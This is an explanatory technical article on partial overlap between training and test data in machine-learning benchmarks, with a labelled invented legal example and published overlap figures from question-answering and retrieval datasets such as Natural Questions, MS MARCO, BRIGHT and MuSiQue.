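# Test partitions that exclude shared source documents, and what they show about memorisation

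## What does it mean for a test record to be partly seen in training?

Machine learning produces a model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit a collection of examples. A close fit proves little, because a model with enough parameters can store the examples. Researchers therefore fit the model on a training set and score it on a test set that was not used in the fitting. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, describe a three-way split that adds a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, with no example in more than one set. The test score should measure generalisation. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, say a model generalises well if the rules it found on the training set also apply in the new situations of interest.

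*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) states the classic assumption behind using a test score to estimate future performance: training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. If the test examples depend on the training examples in a way that future examples will not, the score will be too high. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) distinguishes the "perceived" generalisation performance, inferred from the test set, from the true performance on the population of interest. Data leakage, the use in training of information that would be missing in real use, raises the perceived performance above the true performance.

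The simplest leak is a test example that also appears in the training set. Most common splitting techniques remove such duplicates, according to Joeres and colleagues, but people do not always check for them. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 time-series datasets in the UCR archive, found test series identical to training series in 17 of them. In another 24, the training and test sets shared a source, such as recordings of the same person, and removing duplicates would not have fixed this.

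### Four levels of separation

A record is one item of a dataset, usually with several parts and a label. A component is a part that can recur in other records, such as a cited law, a passage, a named person or a protein. A source document is a component that is a text the record cites or draws on.

Consider a dataset for finding conflicts between laws. Each record r has an identifier i, a higher law a, a local rule b that cites it, an expert's minimal revision v that removes any conflict from the rule, and a label y. The model reads a and b and must predict y. To decide whether two things are the same one needs a key k, which may be an identifier, a normalised text or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text). The test records that are new under a key are then

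New(k) = { r ∈ Test : k(r) ∉ k(Train) },

where k(Train) is the set of all keys that occur in training. Different keys give different levels of separation.

| Level | Key k(r) | What a test record may not have in common with any training record |
|---|---|---|
| No shared record identifier | i | its number in the dataset |
| No shared text | (a, b) | the complete input, law and rule |
| No shared tuple | (a, v) | the law together with the revision |
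| No shared component | a | the law, whatever accompanies it |

A tuple is a particular combination of components. The tuple-new subset, New(a, v), contains the test records whose combination of a and v does not appear in training. The strict subset, New(a), also called component-disjoint, contains the test records whose component a does not appear in training at all. A test record outside one of these subsets is a seen record with respect to that tuple or component.

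The strict subset always lies inside the tuple-new subset, provided the chosen component belongs to the tuple. Suppose a test record is not tuple-new. Then some training record has the same pair (a, v), and therefore the same law, so the test record cannot be in the strict subset. Hence New(a) ⊆ New(a, v). The reverse does not hold, since a law seen in training can appear in the test set with a different revision. The difference, New(a, v) \ New(a), contains the test records with a new combination and a familiar component. A tuple-new test set includes these records, so a model can still benefit from whatever it stored about the law.

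A test record that repeats a training text does not necessarily repeat a training tuple, because the revision is not part of the input. If two experts had revised the same rule differently, a test record could have a text seen in training and still count as tuple-new.

Whether a test record counts as seen in training depends heavily on the level at which overlap is measured. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a corpus of patients' messages for sorting by urgency, which a program generated by wrapping a small stock of symptom phrases in varying openings, time expressions and closing lines. One evaluation split of 114,321 rows shared no exact text with training and no phrase families, the unit used to make the split. Yet every row contained a phrase that also occurred in training, and that phrase carried the label. The split's log had included this overlap from the start, but nobody read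 that field. Real benchmarks have milder versions of the same problem. In the set of Chinese legislative conflicts used in *TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026), no identifier recurs, but 452 of 696 test records share a law-and-revision tuple with training.

### An invented example

The following records and laws are invented. The Noise Act caps fines at 500, requires a warrant for seizures and stops building work at 22:00. The Market Act sets a minimum of two years for stall licences, the Well Act makes drawing water free, and the Tree Act requires a permit for felling. The Ferry Act has no provision on bicycles. If a rule conflicts with nothing, its revision is identical to the rule.

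Training records:

| Record | Law cited | Local rule | Revision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Noise Act | Night noise: fine up to 900 | Night noise: fine up to 500 | conflict |
| R2 | Noise Act | Night noise: fine up to 700 | Night noise: fine up to 500 | conflict |
| R3 | Noise Act | Wardens may seize loudspeakers | Wardens may seize loudspeakers with a warrant | conflict |
| R4 | Market Act | Stall licences last one year | Stall licences last two years | conflict |
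| R5 | Market Act | Stall licences last three years | unchanged | no conflict |
| R6 | Market Act | Stalls close at 18:00 | unchanged | no conflict |
| R7 | Well Act | Wells close at dusk | unchanged | no conflict |
| R8 | Well Act | Staff test wells each spring | unchanged | no conflict |

Test records:

| Record | Law cited | Local rule | Revision | Label | New text? | New tuple? | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
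| T1 | Noise Act | Night noise: fine up to 900 | Night noise: fine up to 500 | conflict | no | no | no |
| T2 | Noise Act | Night noise: fine up to 1,200 | Night noise: fine up to 500 | conflict | yes | no | no |
| T3 | Noise Act | Building work stops at midnight | Building work stops at 22:00 | conflict | yes | yes | no |
| T4 | Well Act | Drawing water costs 2 a day | Drawing water is free | conflict | yes | yes | no |
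| T5 | Tree Act | Owners may fell any tree | Owners may fell a tree with a permit | conflict | yes | yes | yes |
| T6 | Ferry Act | Ferries carry bicycles free | unchanged | no conflict | yes | yes | yes |

All six test records have their own identifiers. A check for shared text removes T1, which repeats R1 word for word because a second town copied the first town's rule. Of the remaining five, four are tuple-new. T2 is not, because although it has its own rule, its law and corrected wording are those of R1 and R2. Only T5 and T6 are in the strict subset.

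That leaves T3 and T4 as the records with a new combination and a familiar law. Every training rule under the Noise Act was in conflict, so a model that answers "conflict" whenever the Noise Act appears gets T3 right without comparing the rule with the law. If it treats the Well Act the same way, it answers "no conflict" and gets T4 wrong. The training records don't provide a shortcut of this kind for T5 and T6.

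Whether a test record is "strict" depends on which component is compared. If T5 came from the same town as R4, it would be strict by law but seen by town. Joeres and colleagues make a similar distinction for records that consist of two entities, such as a drug and the protein it binds to: the training and test sets can be separated by drug alone, or by both drug and protein. Whether a record is strict also depends on which training set is considered. Most language models were trained earlier on web text, and evaluators do not know what that text contained, as *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out. A model trained on the Tree Act at that stage has seen it, regardless of the entry in the last column of the table above.

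A component seen in training is also not always a flaw in the test. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* says that the validity of a split depends on the task. A system that must classify people it has never met needs a split by person, while a system that must re-identify known people needs new recordings of the same people. In the legal example, the validity of the split depends on whether users will bring rules under laws that the training set already covers.

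### Memorisation, whole and in part

Recent work on language models mostly defines memorisation for whole pieces of training text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say loosely that a model has memorised a training sequence if it assigns the sequence an unusually high probability, which indicates that the model encodes information about it. Extraction is narrower, and means that a prompt makes the model reproduce the sequence. Because some text is easy to predict, Cooper and colleagues judge whether a probability is unusually high by comparison with similar text outside the training data. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages, so reproducing such a short text is poor evidence that the model stored it.

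Another definition, counterfactual memorisation, works by subtraction. In the form that *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates, it is

mem(x) = (mean accuracy on x of models whose training included x) − (mean accuracy on x of models whose training did not).

Verbatim recall of a whole item could explain success on T1 but not on T3, which has no twin in training. Success on T3 could come from reuse of memorised content, which means getting a test record right through something stored about one of its components in training, without working out the record itself. One could measure this reuse with the same subtraction, by training once with R1 to R3 and once without them and comparing the answers to T3. Using a strict subset instead takes less compute but is less exact, because it compares different records, while the subtraction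 keeps the record fixed and changes the training.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between verbatim and factual memorisation. They generated documents about made-up events, trained models on them, and asked questions about the events. Verbatim memorisation is exact reproduction of a training text. Factual memorisation is the ability to use a fact from the documents in a new setting, and they note that people nearly always want this in a language model. Reusing stored content is therefore not a defect in itself, but it is misleading when someone reads the score as skill at a different task, such as comparing a rule with a law. Their two main ways of holding out data also match the levels above. The "document split" withholds some documents about every event, so the test texts are new but the events are familiar, as in T3 and T4.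 The "event split" withholds everything about a third of the events, as the strict subset does with laws.

### Scores, gains and seeds

A baseline is the method, usually a simpler one, that researchers compare a new method against. The gain is the new method's score minus the baseline's score on the same records.

For tasks with several classes, the score is often macro-F1. Precision is the share of a model's answers for a class that are right, recall is the share of the class's records that the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A model that answers "conflict" for all six test records above is right five times out of six, an accuracy of 0.83. Its F1 is 0.91 for "conflict" and 0 for "no conflict", so its macro-F1 is 0.45. Macro-F1 can also mean the harmonic mean of average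 precision and average recall. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) showed that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. Here, macro-F1 always means the average of the F1 values.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed, which set the starting values of some weights and the order of the data, so any spread between seeds was noise from training. This noise varies greatly between tasks. Over five seeds, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured a variance in accuracy of 12.83 on the reasoning test COPA, a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and a variance of 0.07 on QQP, a question-matching task. A one-point gain from a single seed would mean almost nothing on COPA but might be meaningful on QQP.

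### Retrieval-style benchmarks

Partial overlap can easily arise in benchmarks built like search engines. *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (Zhan, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a test collection for search as a corpus of texts, a set of queries, and labels that mark which texts are relevant to which queries. In MS MARCO, a widely used benchmark of this kind, half a million training queries and all the test queries share one corpus of about 8.8 million web passages. Here, a benchmark is retrieval-style when the task pairs a query or a claim with documents from a pool that training also uses. The legal example qualifies because its local rules serve as queries and the laws are the pool.

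Zhan and colleagues grade test queries by the entities they mention. "Full overlap" means that some training query has exactly the same set of entities, which corresponds to a shared tuple. "Partial overlap" corresponds to a familiar component in a new combination, and "zero overlap" to the strict subset. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) distinguishes question overlap, where a training question is a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer, from answer overlap, where any training question has the same answer. A model can recall the whole item if there is question overlap, but can reuse only the answer if there is answer overlap alone. Splitting the questions at random does not prevent answer overlap, since many questions can share an answer.

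## How much partial overlap do retrieval and question-answering benchmarks contain?

### Repeated questions and repeated answers

In open-domain question answering, a model must answer a factual question without being given a passage that contains the answer. Lewis and colleagues measured question overlap and answer overlap in three widely used datasets for this task. Natural Questions and WebQuestions consist of search-engine queries, and TriviaQA consists of questions from trivia websites. None of the three has exact duplicate questions.

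Lewis and colleagues counted answer overlap automatically by lower-casing the test answers, stripping punctuation and articles, and searching for the same string among the training answers. They used human annotators to find question overlap, because automatic detection misses some paraphrases and reports false ones. They drew 1,000 question-answer pairs at random from each test set. For each pair, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and noted any paraphrase that had the same answer. Two annotators judged the same sample of 100 pairs and agreed 93% of the time.

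| Test set | Test questions | Answer occurs in training | Paraphrase of the question occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

In a sample of 100 paraphrases, 81 differed from the training question by only one or two words, and only 5 required more sophisticated understanding of language. TriviaQA has higher answer overlap partly because its answer key accepts an average of 13.7 forms of each answer, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions, and one matching form is enough to count as overlap.

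Lewis and colleagues also scored models separately on the different kinds of question. For Natural Questions, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

| Model | All questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

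Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves Wikipedia passages and answers from them, while T5-11B and BART answer from their parameters without retrieving text. The lookup returns the answer to the most similar training question, so it cannot answer correctly when the answer is not in the training set. The "answer overlap only" column covers partial overlap, where the question is new but its answer appears in the training set. Even Fusion-in-Decoder scored 14 points higher on these questions than on questions without overlap.

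In the published version of their study, Lewis and colleagues report a mean difference of 61 points between repeated and non-repeated questions. That average seems to include the lookups. Without them, the mean difference calculated from the scores in the preprint's table is about 56 points.

Memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Common answers, such as countries and public figures, are likely to appear in the training data, so the questions without overlap are about rarer things and might be harder for any model. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for BART's fall to 0.8%, almost the level of the lookup. Lewis and colleagues concluded that BART could not produce answers that were not in its training data.

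### Repeated passages

In a search benchmark, a test query can also have the same answer passage as a training query. Zhan and colleagues checked for this overlap in the test queries of the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks, which use MS MARCO's corpus and training queries. They also compared the queries' entities and intents, adding 100 queries from MS MARCO's development set for those comparisons.

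To compare entities and intents, they fetched up to 20 similar training queries for each test query. Half came from a word-matching search and half from an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. Three annotators then judged how much each test query had in common with the training queries fetched for it.

| What the test query shares with training | TREC 2019 (43 queries) | TREC 2020 (54 queries) | MS MARCO sample (100 queries) |
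|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same entities | 63% | 54% | 45% |
| Some entities | 30% | 39% | 51% |
| No entities | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| The same intent | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| A similar intent | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| Neither the same nor a similar intent | 21% | 41% | 47% |
| A perfectly relevant passage | 26% | 31% | – |
| A passage at least highly relevant | 60% | 46% | – |
| A passage at least somewhat relevant | 79% | 76% | – |

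The annotators agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for entities and 0.54 for intents. The true overlap is probably higher than the figures in the table, because the annotators saw only the candidates, not the whole training set.

Zhan and colleagues calculated the passage figures from existing relevance judgements. For each TREC query, assessors had graded passages on a four-point scale. Zhan and colleagues checked whether any relevant passage for a test query was also labelled relevant for a training query, and repeated the count with three cut-offs for "relevant" on the test side. Passages average 56 words, so two queries that share one are probably about much the same thing. A model could also do well on such a test query by remembering which passages were labelled relevant in training.

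A lower cut-off counts more passages per query, which gives each query more chances of a match, so the 79% and 76% partly reflect how many passages the assessors graded. By contrast, most queries in MS MARCO's development set have only one labelled passage, so few matches turn up, and Zhan and colleagues left the set out of this count. The 26% and 31% are more informative, because in those cases the model was trained to retrieve one of the best possible answers to the test query.

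These percentages are rough because the test sets have only 43 queries for 2019 and 54 for 2020. The 26% is 11 queries, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 40%, and the 31% is 17 queries, with an interval of about 21% to 45%. The difference between the two years could therefore be due to chance. Only 9 queries from 2019 and 13 from 2020 share no relevant passage with the training data, and only 3 and 4 share no entity. Three or four queries are too few for re-scoring models, and Zhan and colleagues instead built new training and test sets from the same data and retrained the models.

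### Recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks also partly overlap with training data, and the overlap is sometimes more uneven. BRIGHT is a search benchmark in which finding the right document takes reasoning, not just matching words. *ReasonRank* is a model for reordering search results, and other researchers have reused its training data. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) compared that training data with BRIGHT in two ways. The query check removed each test query whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with that of a training query. The document check removed each test query whose gold document, the one the benchmark counts as correct, was in the training data.

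| Part of BRIGHT | Test queries | Left after the query check | Left after the document check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 103 | 41 | 103 |
| Economics | 103 | 70 | 103 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 142 | 142 | 11 |
| AoPS (competition mathematics) | 111 | 101 | 17 |
| TheoremQA (two sets) | 270 | 270 | 212 |

An audit that checks only one component can miss almost all of the overlap in another. In LeetCode, 131 of the 142 queries have a gold document that occurs in training, but the query check finds no overlap. No gold document in Biology occurs in training, although 62 queries nearly repeat a training query.

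Only 276 of the 148,107 training documents caused all the losses in the last column, so a training set can be more than 99.8% free of test documents and still cover most of a test set. The document check is looser than Zhan and colleagues' passage count because it does not show whether the training data presented the shared document as a right or a wrong result. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* omits ReasonRank from its comparisons because of the overlap.

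Researchers can also remove overlap from the training data, which keeps the test set whole. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) did this with the same data, dropping 133 of 6,721 training records as possible overlaps with BRIGHT. The paper cautions that such screening does not prove that all semantic overlap has been removed.

Some overlap between training and test data is trivial. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) describes a benchmark for retrieving code written in the language of a business-software platform. No complete pair of question and code occurs in both training and test. An audit for shared runs of 13 words, with texts shorter than that compared whole, flagged 22.83% of the test records in one subset. The match was only in the code in 14.15% of the records, only in the question in 6.60%, and in both in 2.08%. All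 46 questions with an exact match were short generic titles such as "Copy an array", and much of the shared code was boilerplate. Having seen such a title in training helps a model little unless the title was paired with the same code.

Irrelevant material can also hide overlap. bAbI is a collection of short generated stories with questions. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis, reduced each record of one bAbI task to the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of the resulting test pairs also occurred in training. The same kind of check on StepGame, another set of generated reasoning problems, found 1.09% overlap, all in the simplest group of problems.

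### Shared concepts behind new questions

Removing repeated questions from a benchmark can still leave overlap in subject matter. A prerequisite graph links each concept in a course to the concepts a student should learn first, and a retrieval system uses it to find the right concepts for a question. *Auditable Strict-Parity Evaluation of Prerequisite-Graph Retrieval for RAG under Leakage Controls* checked two benchmarks for this kind of retrieval, LectureBank-Full and MOOC-CS. It looked for repeated question text and repeated target concepts, which are the concepts the system should retrieve.

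*Canonical Prerequisite Splits Are Heavily Templated*, a summary on the learning site 1cademy, reports that the original training and test splits shared 92 questions and 80 target concepts on LectureBank-Full, and 68 questions and 60 target concepts on MOOC-CS. 1cademy's *Residual Target Overlap on Question-Disjoint Prerequisite Splits* reports that splits with no shared question text still had 4 target concepts in common on LectureBank-Full and 16 on MOOC-CS. Removing the repeated questions therefore removed most of the concept overlap, but about a quarter of it remained on MOOC-CS.

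A further split also removed the shared concepts. 1cademy's *Bounded Held-Out Targets After Strictest Leakage Control* reports that this left only 21 distinct target concepts in the LectureBank-Full test set and 18 in the MOOC-CS test set, and that the questions about them came from two templates or families. The audit therefore limited its conclusions to curated, template-based questions.

Benchmark designers can avoid shared concepts or entities if they plan for this from the start. *IRC-Bench* (2026), in which a system must recognise an unnamed entity from someone's reminiscences, puts all records about an entity in the same partition, so its training, development and test sets share no entities. Models may still know the entities from earlier training on web text, but the benchmark allows this because knowledge of entities is part of the task.

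### Overlap between training mixtures and whole benchmarks

Developers usually train embedding models on a mixture of many datasets and test them on suites that combine many others. Audits of these suites mostly count datasets and not records. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), on a leading suite for text embeddings, defines a zero-shot score

z = 1 − n_train / n_total,

where n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train the number of those on which the model trained. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct, for example, has a score of 95% on the English version. Training on a dataset here normally means using its training split. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) notes that in most cases models have not used the relevance labels of the test split. A low z therefore points to familiar sources and styles of question, and perhaps to shared passages, but not to leaked test answers.

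Benchmark suites and training mixtures draw on the same few datasets. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) examined the training data of several models and found that Snowflake's Arctic embedding model trained on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, all of which are also in the retrieval suite BEIR. The second version of MTEB's retrieval benchmark excludes MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers often train on them, according to *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025). *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) reports that five of the ten tasks in the first version of ViDoRe, a benchmark for retrieving document pages as images, come from the same distribution as a common training set.

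Developers disclose their models' training data inconsistently. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, compared its tasks with the declared training data of 33 models. Fifteen had been trained on data from at least one task, with overlap as high as 65%. Eleven had no declared overlap, and the training datasets of the other seven were not disclosed. *MVEB* lists these seven as unknown, because assuming they had no overlap would have given them a perfect score.

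Even full disclosure of datasets would not cover the web text on which many models are first trained. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples from four web corpora for 13-word sequences from 12 benchmarks. BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU stood out for their matches with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational text. The matches came from encyclopedic passages and did not reveal the answers.

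### From overlap to reuse

These counts show that a model had an opportunity to reuse something from training, but not that it did so. Papers sometimes infer memorisation from overlap alone. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) found that WavCaps, a training collection of captioned sounds, contains nearly a fifth of the AudioCaps test set, and said that any model trained on the relevant part of WavCaps without a filter "will have memorized" that fifth. The overlap shows that such a model was exposed to the clips. Whether it memorised them, and whether that helps it match a clip to the right caption, depends on the model and how long it trained.

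*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) provides a rough test of whether embedding models make use of training overlap. It scored models on original test texts and on transformed versions of them. Models that relied on memorised wording should lose more points from the change on datasets they had trained on. On the English datasets, the average loss was instead 0.49 points smaller where the records showed training overlap. This is evidence against heavy reliance on exact wording, but only weak evidence against reuse of components, because a fact or an association between a topic and a label can survive a change of wording. The analysis was also exploratory and relied on declared training data, so some of the supposedly clean cases may have had overlap too.

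## How can remembering one component raise a score?

What a model stores about a component determines which test records become easier. The simplest thing it can store is the label that usually goes with the component.

### A component that predicts the label

Suppose ten training records cite the same law and eight of them have the label "conflict". A model that answers "conflict" whenever it sees this law will be right about 80% of the time on new records that cite it, as long as the mix of labels stays the same. It does not have to read the local rule at all. If n(a) is the number of training records that cite law a, and n(a, y) the number of those with label y, then the share of that label under the law is

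p(y | a) = n(a, y) / n(a).

A model that knows only the law does best by choosing the label with the largest share.

In the invented example, the shortcut that gets T3 right and T4 wrong is to choose the usual label for each law. It gives the right answer for seven of the eight training records, while giving the same answer every time is right for only four.

Researchers measure how much a component reveals about the answer with a component-only baseline, a model that sees only that component. Many of the known cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, for which paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, their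 better classifier reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. They then had GPT-4 and two other language models write hypotheses from the same instructions, and accuracy on these datasets was between 86% and 96%.

Some single words were enough to predict the label. Proebsting and Poliak searched for them using the same fraction as above, calculated for words instead of laws, with a threshold of 0.8. The word "sleeping" occurs more than 1,700 times in their SNLI training data, and 84% of the hypotheses that contain it are contradictions. The premises describe photographs of people doing things, so a worker who needs a false statement can write that the people are asleep. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes a similar 2019 result by Schuster and colleagues on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. Models given only the claim were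 competitive with models that were also given the evidence.

Some datasets pass this kind of check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two language models that saw only the hypothesis, compared with 77% to 88% when they saw both sentences. The hypothesis-only scores are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, but the models did not necessarily do worse than guessing. A model that gives the same answer to every record in a balanced three-class dataset has a macro-F1 of only 17%, even though it is right a third of the time. A low score is more convincing if the baseline was trained on the dataset's own records, because otherwise it had no chance to learn their cues.

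A component-only baseline can score high without remembering particular components. Proebsting and Poliak's classifier, trained on SNLI, reached 88% on unseen hypotheses written by GPT-4 because it had learned habits of wording that humans and GPT-4 share. To distinguish memory from habits of wording, one can score the baseline on seen records and on the strict subset. If the baseline relies on the remembered label of a particular law, its advantage should disappear when the law is new, but a habit of wording should still help.

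### A passage that tends to be relevant

In search, the stored information can be about a passage. A dense retriever turns the query into a vector q and each passage into a vector d, and ranks the passages by the dot product

s(q, d) = q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ.

Training raises the score of a query and a passage that annotators marked as relevant to it. If training could move the passage vector directly, a step of size η would change d to d + ηq. The passage's score for some other query q′ would then become

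q′ · (d + ηq) = q′ · d + η(q′ · q).

The score for the new query rises whenever q′ · q is positive, which is likely if query vectors have much in common. In practice, training changes the parameters of the network that produces the vectors, so this is only an approximation.

Suppose vectors have two coordinates, where the first is common to all queries and the second separates two topics. The training query is q = (2, 1), and a new query on the other topic is q′ = (2, −1). For the new query, passage d = (1, 2) scores 0 and passage e = (1, 1.5) scores 0.5, so e ranks higher. One training step with η = 1 moves d to (3, 3). Its score for the new query rises to 3, so it now ranks above e, although nobody labelled it relevant to that topic. The order also changes if the retriever scales all vectors to the same length.

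In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) planted such a preference in training data to test whether retrievers would learn it. They combined 1,000 queries, each paired with a relevant document, with about 200,000 documents that nobody had judged. In one version, they put a meaningless marker at the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the unjudged ones. Two small retrievers trained on this version had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the marker, even though only half of the relevant documents in the test set had it. Retrievers trained with the marker spread evenly showed no such effect, nor did BM25, a word-matching method that does not learn from relevance labels.

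Valentini and colleagues then looked for preferences in three high-performing retrievers. They fitted a simple classifier to one retriever's document vectors, without any queries. On most datasets it could tell relevant documents from unjudged ones that were not in its training data, although on two scientific and medical datasets it did little better than chance. Among relevant documents, all three retrievers mostly ranked those the classifier scored high above those it scored low. High-scoring documents tended to be general, self-contained explanations, while low-scoring ones were often fragments or practical instructions. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from these real retrievers shows only an association. The causal evidence comes from the planted marker.

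If a retriever learns to prefer a kind of document, such as encyclopedic prose, it also applies that preference to documents that were not in training. A test subset that excludes passages seen in training therefore removes the effect of anything the retriever stored about a particular passage, but not of the general preference.

### A stored answer or correction

A model may also remember the answer that goes with a component. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found that retrievers favour passages containing an answer to which the model already assigns a high probability. For each of eight retrievers, they took 1,000 simple facts, each with an expected answer and an alternative of the same type. They measured how much more probable the expected answer was under the model, then compared the retrieval scores of short passages containing one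 answer or the other.

In one test, both passages stated the relation that the query asked about, so only the answer differed. In the other, the passage with the expected answer stated the wrong relation. For example, if the query asks where someone was born and the model expects Vienna, the choice might be between "she was born in Graz" and "she died in Vienna". In both tests, the more strongly a model expected an answer, the more its retrieval score tended to favour the passage containing it. The correlations were modest but positive for every retriever, ranging from 0.21 to 0.52 in the first test and from 0.13 to 0.30 in the second. Avigad and colleagues used only facts for which the model preferred the expected answer, so the results do not show how often this happens with ordinary queries.

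The remembered answers here came from the models' own knowledge, not from a benchmark's training set, so dividing the records more strictly would not remove them.

In legal data, the stored item can be a correction. Liu and Tan note that different rules that violate the same law often receive the same or nearly the same revision. A model trained on these revisions could compare a new rule with a remembered revision instead of with the law. In the invented example, this works for T2 because R1 and R2 both had the revision "fine up to 500" and T2's rule sets a different fine. It fails for T3 because no training record had a correction for building hours.

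### New pairs of familiar words

Removing repeated tuples from a test set would remove T2 but leave T3. A model could then no longer reuse the exact correction, but it could still reuse the Noise Act's usual label. The share p(y | a) depends only on the law, so it is just as useful when the law appears with a new revision.

Research on word pairs has measured how large this remaining effect can be. One task is to decide how two nouns are related, for example whether "animal" is a hypernym of "dog", meaning a more general term for it. Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, compared two classifiers on BLESS, a dataset of about 14,000 pairs built around 200 concepts, with four possible relations. They represented each word by a vector summarising the contexts in which it occurs. Concat received the two vectors joined end to end, while Diff received their coordinate-by-coordinate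 differences and the squares of those differences.

| Test pairs | Accuracy of Concat | Accuracy of Diff |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, familiar words | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| New pairs, new words | 0.76 | 0.84 |

All the test pairs in the first row are tuple-new, because their words recur only in different pairs. For the second row, Roller and colleagues held out one concept at a time, trained on the other 199, and dropped every training pair whose second word also occurred in the test set. Concat lost 22 points and Diff lost 6, which put Diff ahead. Roller and colleagues concluded that Concat had been memorising words rather than learning the relation. Even on new words, Concat scored far above the 0.46 obtained by always choosing the most common relation.

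Levy and colleagues studied the same problem, now known as lexical memorisation, in 2015. A model learns that "animal" is usually a hypernym and accepts almost any pair with "animal" in that position. A linear classifier on two joined word vectors u and v is especially prone to this because it computes w₁ · u + w₂ · v, where w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. The second word therefore adds the same amount to the score whatever the first word is.

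Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, made a similar comparison for pairs of a name and a category, such as Marie Curie and "scientist". They divided the test data into 83 folds and, for each fold, removed every training pair that shared a name or a category with it. On these zero-overlap folds, a linear classifier distinguished right from wrong categories for a name with an F1 of only 0.55, lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by answering "yes" to every pair.

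A neural network with two hidden layers did better, but overlap greatly inflated its score when the wrong categories were similar to the right ones, such as "astronomer" for a politician. Its F1 was then 0.83 with overlap and 0.69 without it, barely above the 0.67 for always answering "yes". When the wrong pairs were correct pairs in reverse order, the network only had to tell names from categories, and removing overlap lowered F1 only from 0.98 to 0.96. Removing overlap also shrank the training sets by about 10% on average, which may account for a small part of the losses.

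### Random and disjoint splits in MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chains simple questions into longer ones that take two to four steps to answer. To say who succeeded the first president of Namibia, for instance, one must find out who that president was and then who came next. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including the ones needed to answer it. The same simple question can be part of up to 100 longer ones, so a random split can easily put it in both training and test data.

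In the published dataset, no simple question, answer to a simple question or supporting paragraph appears in both the training and the evaluation data. To measure the effect of this restriction, Trivedi and colleagues also made a version with a random split and trained three models on each version. The full model reads the question and all the paragraphs. The one-paragraph model selects a single paragraph and answers from it, although every question needs at least two. The component-only baseline reads the paragraphs but not the question. Answer F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

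| Model | Answer F1, random split | Answer F1, disjoint split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.3 | 42.3 | 45.0 |
| One paragraph | 85.1 | 32.0 | 53.1 |
| No question | 69.5 | 3.4 | 66.1 |

With a random split, a model could score almost 70 without seeing the question. It could also identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 42.3, which fell to 0.0 on the disjoint split. One would expect this if the model recognised paragraphs from training and remembered which answers went with them. The overlap also hid most of the benefit of reading more than one paragraph. The full model beat the one-paragraph model by only 2.2 points on the random split, but by 10.3 points on the disjoint split.

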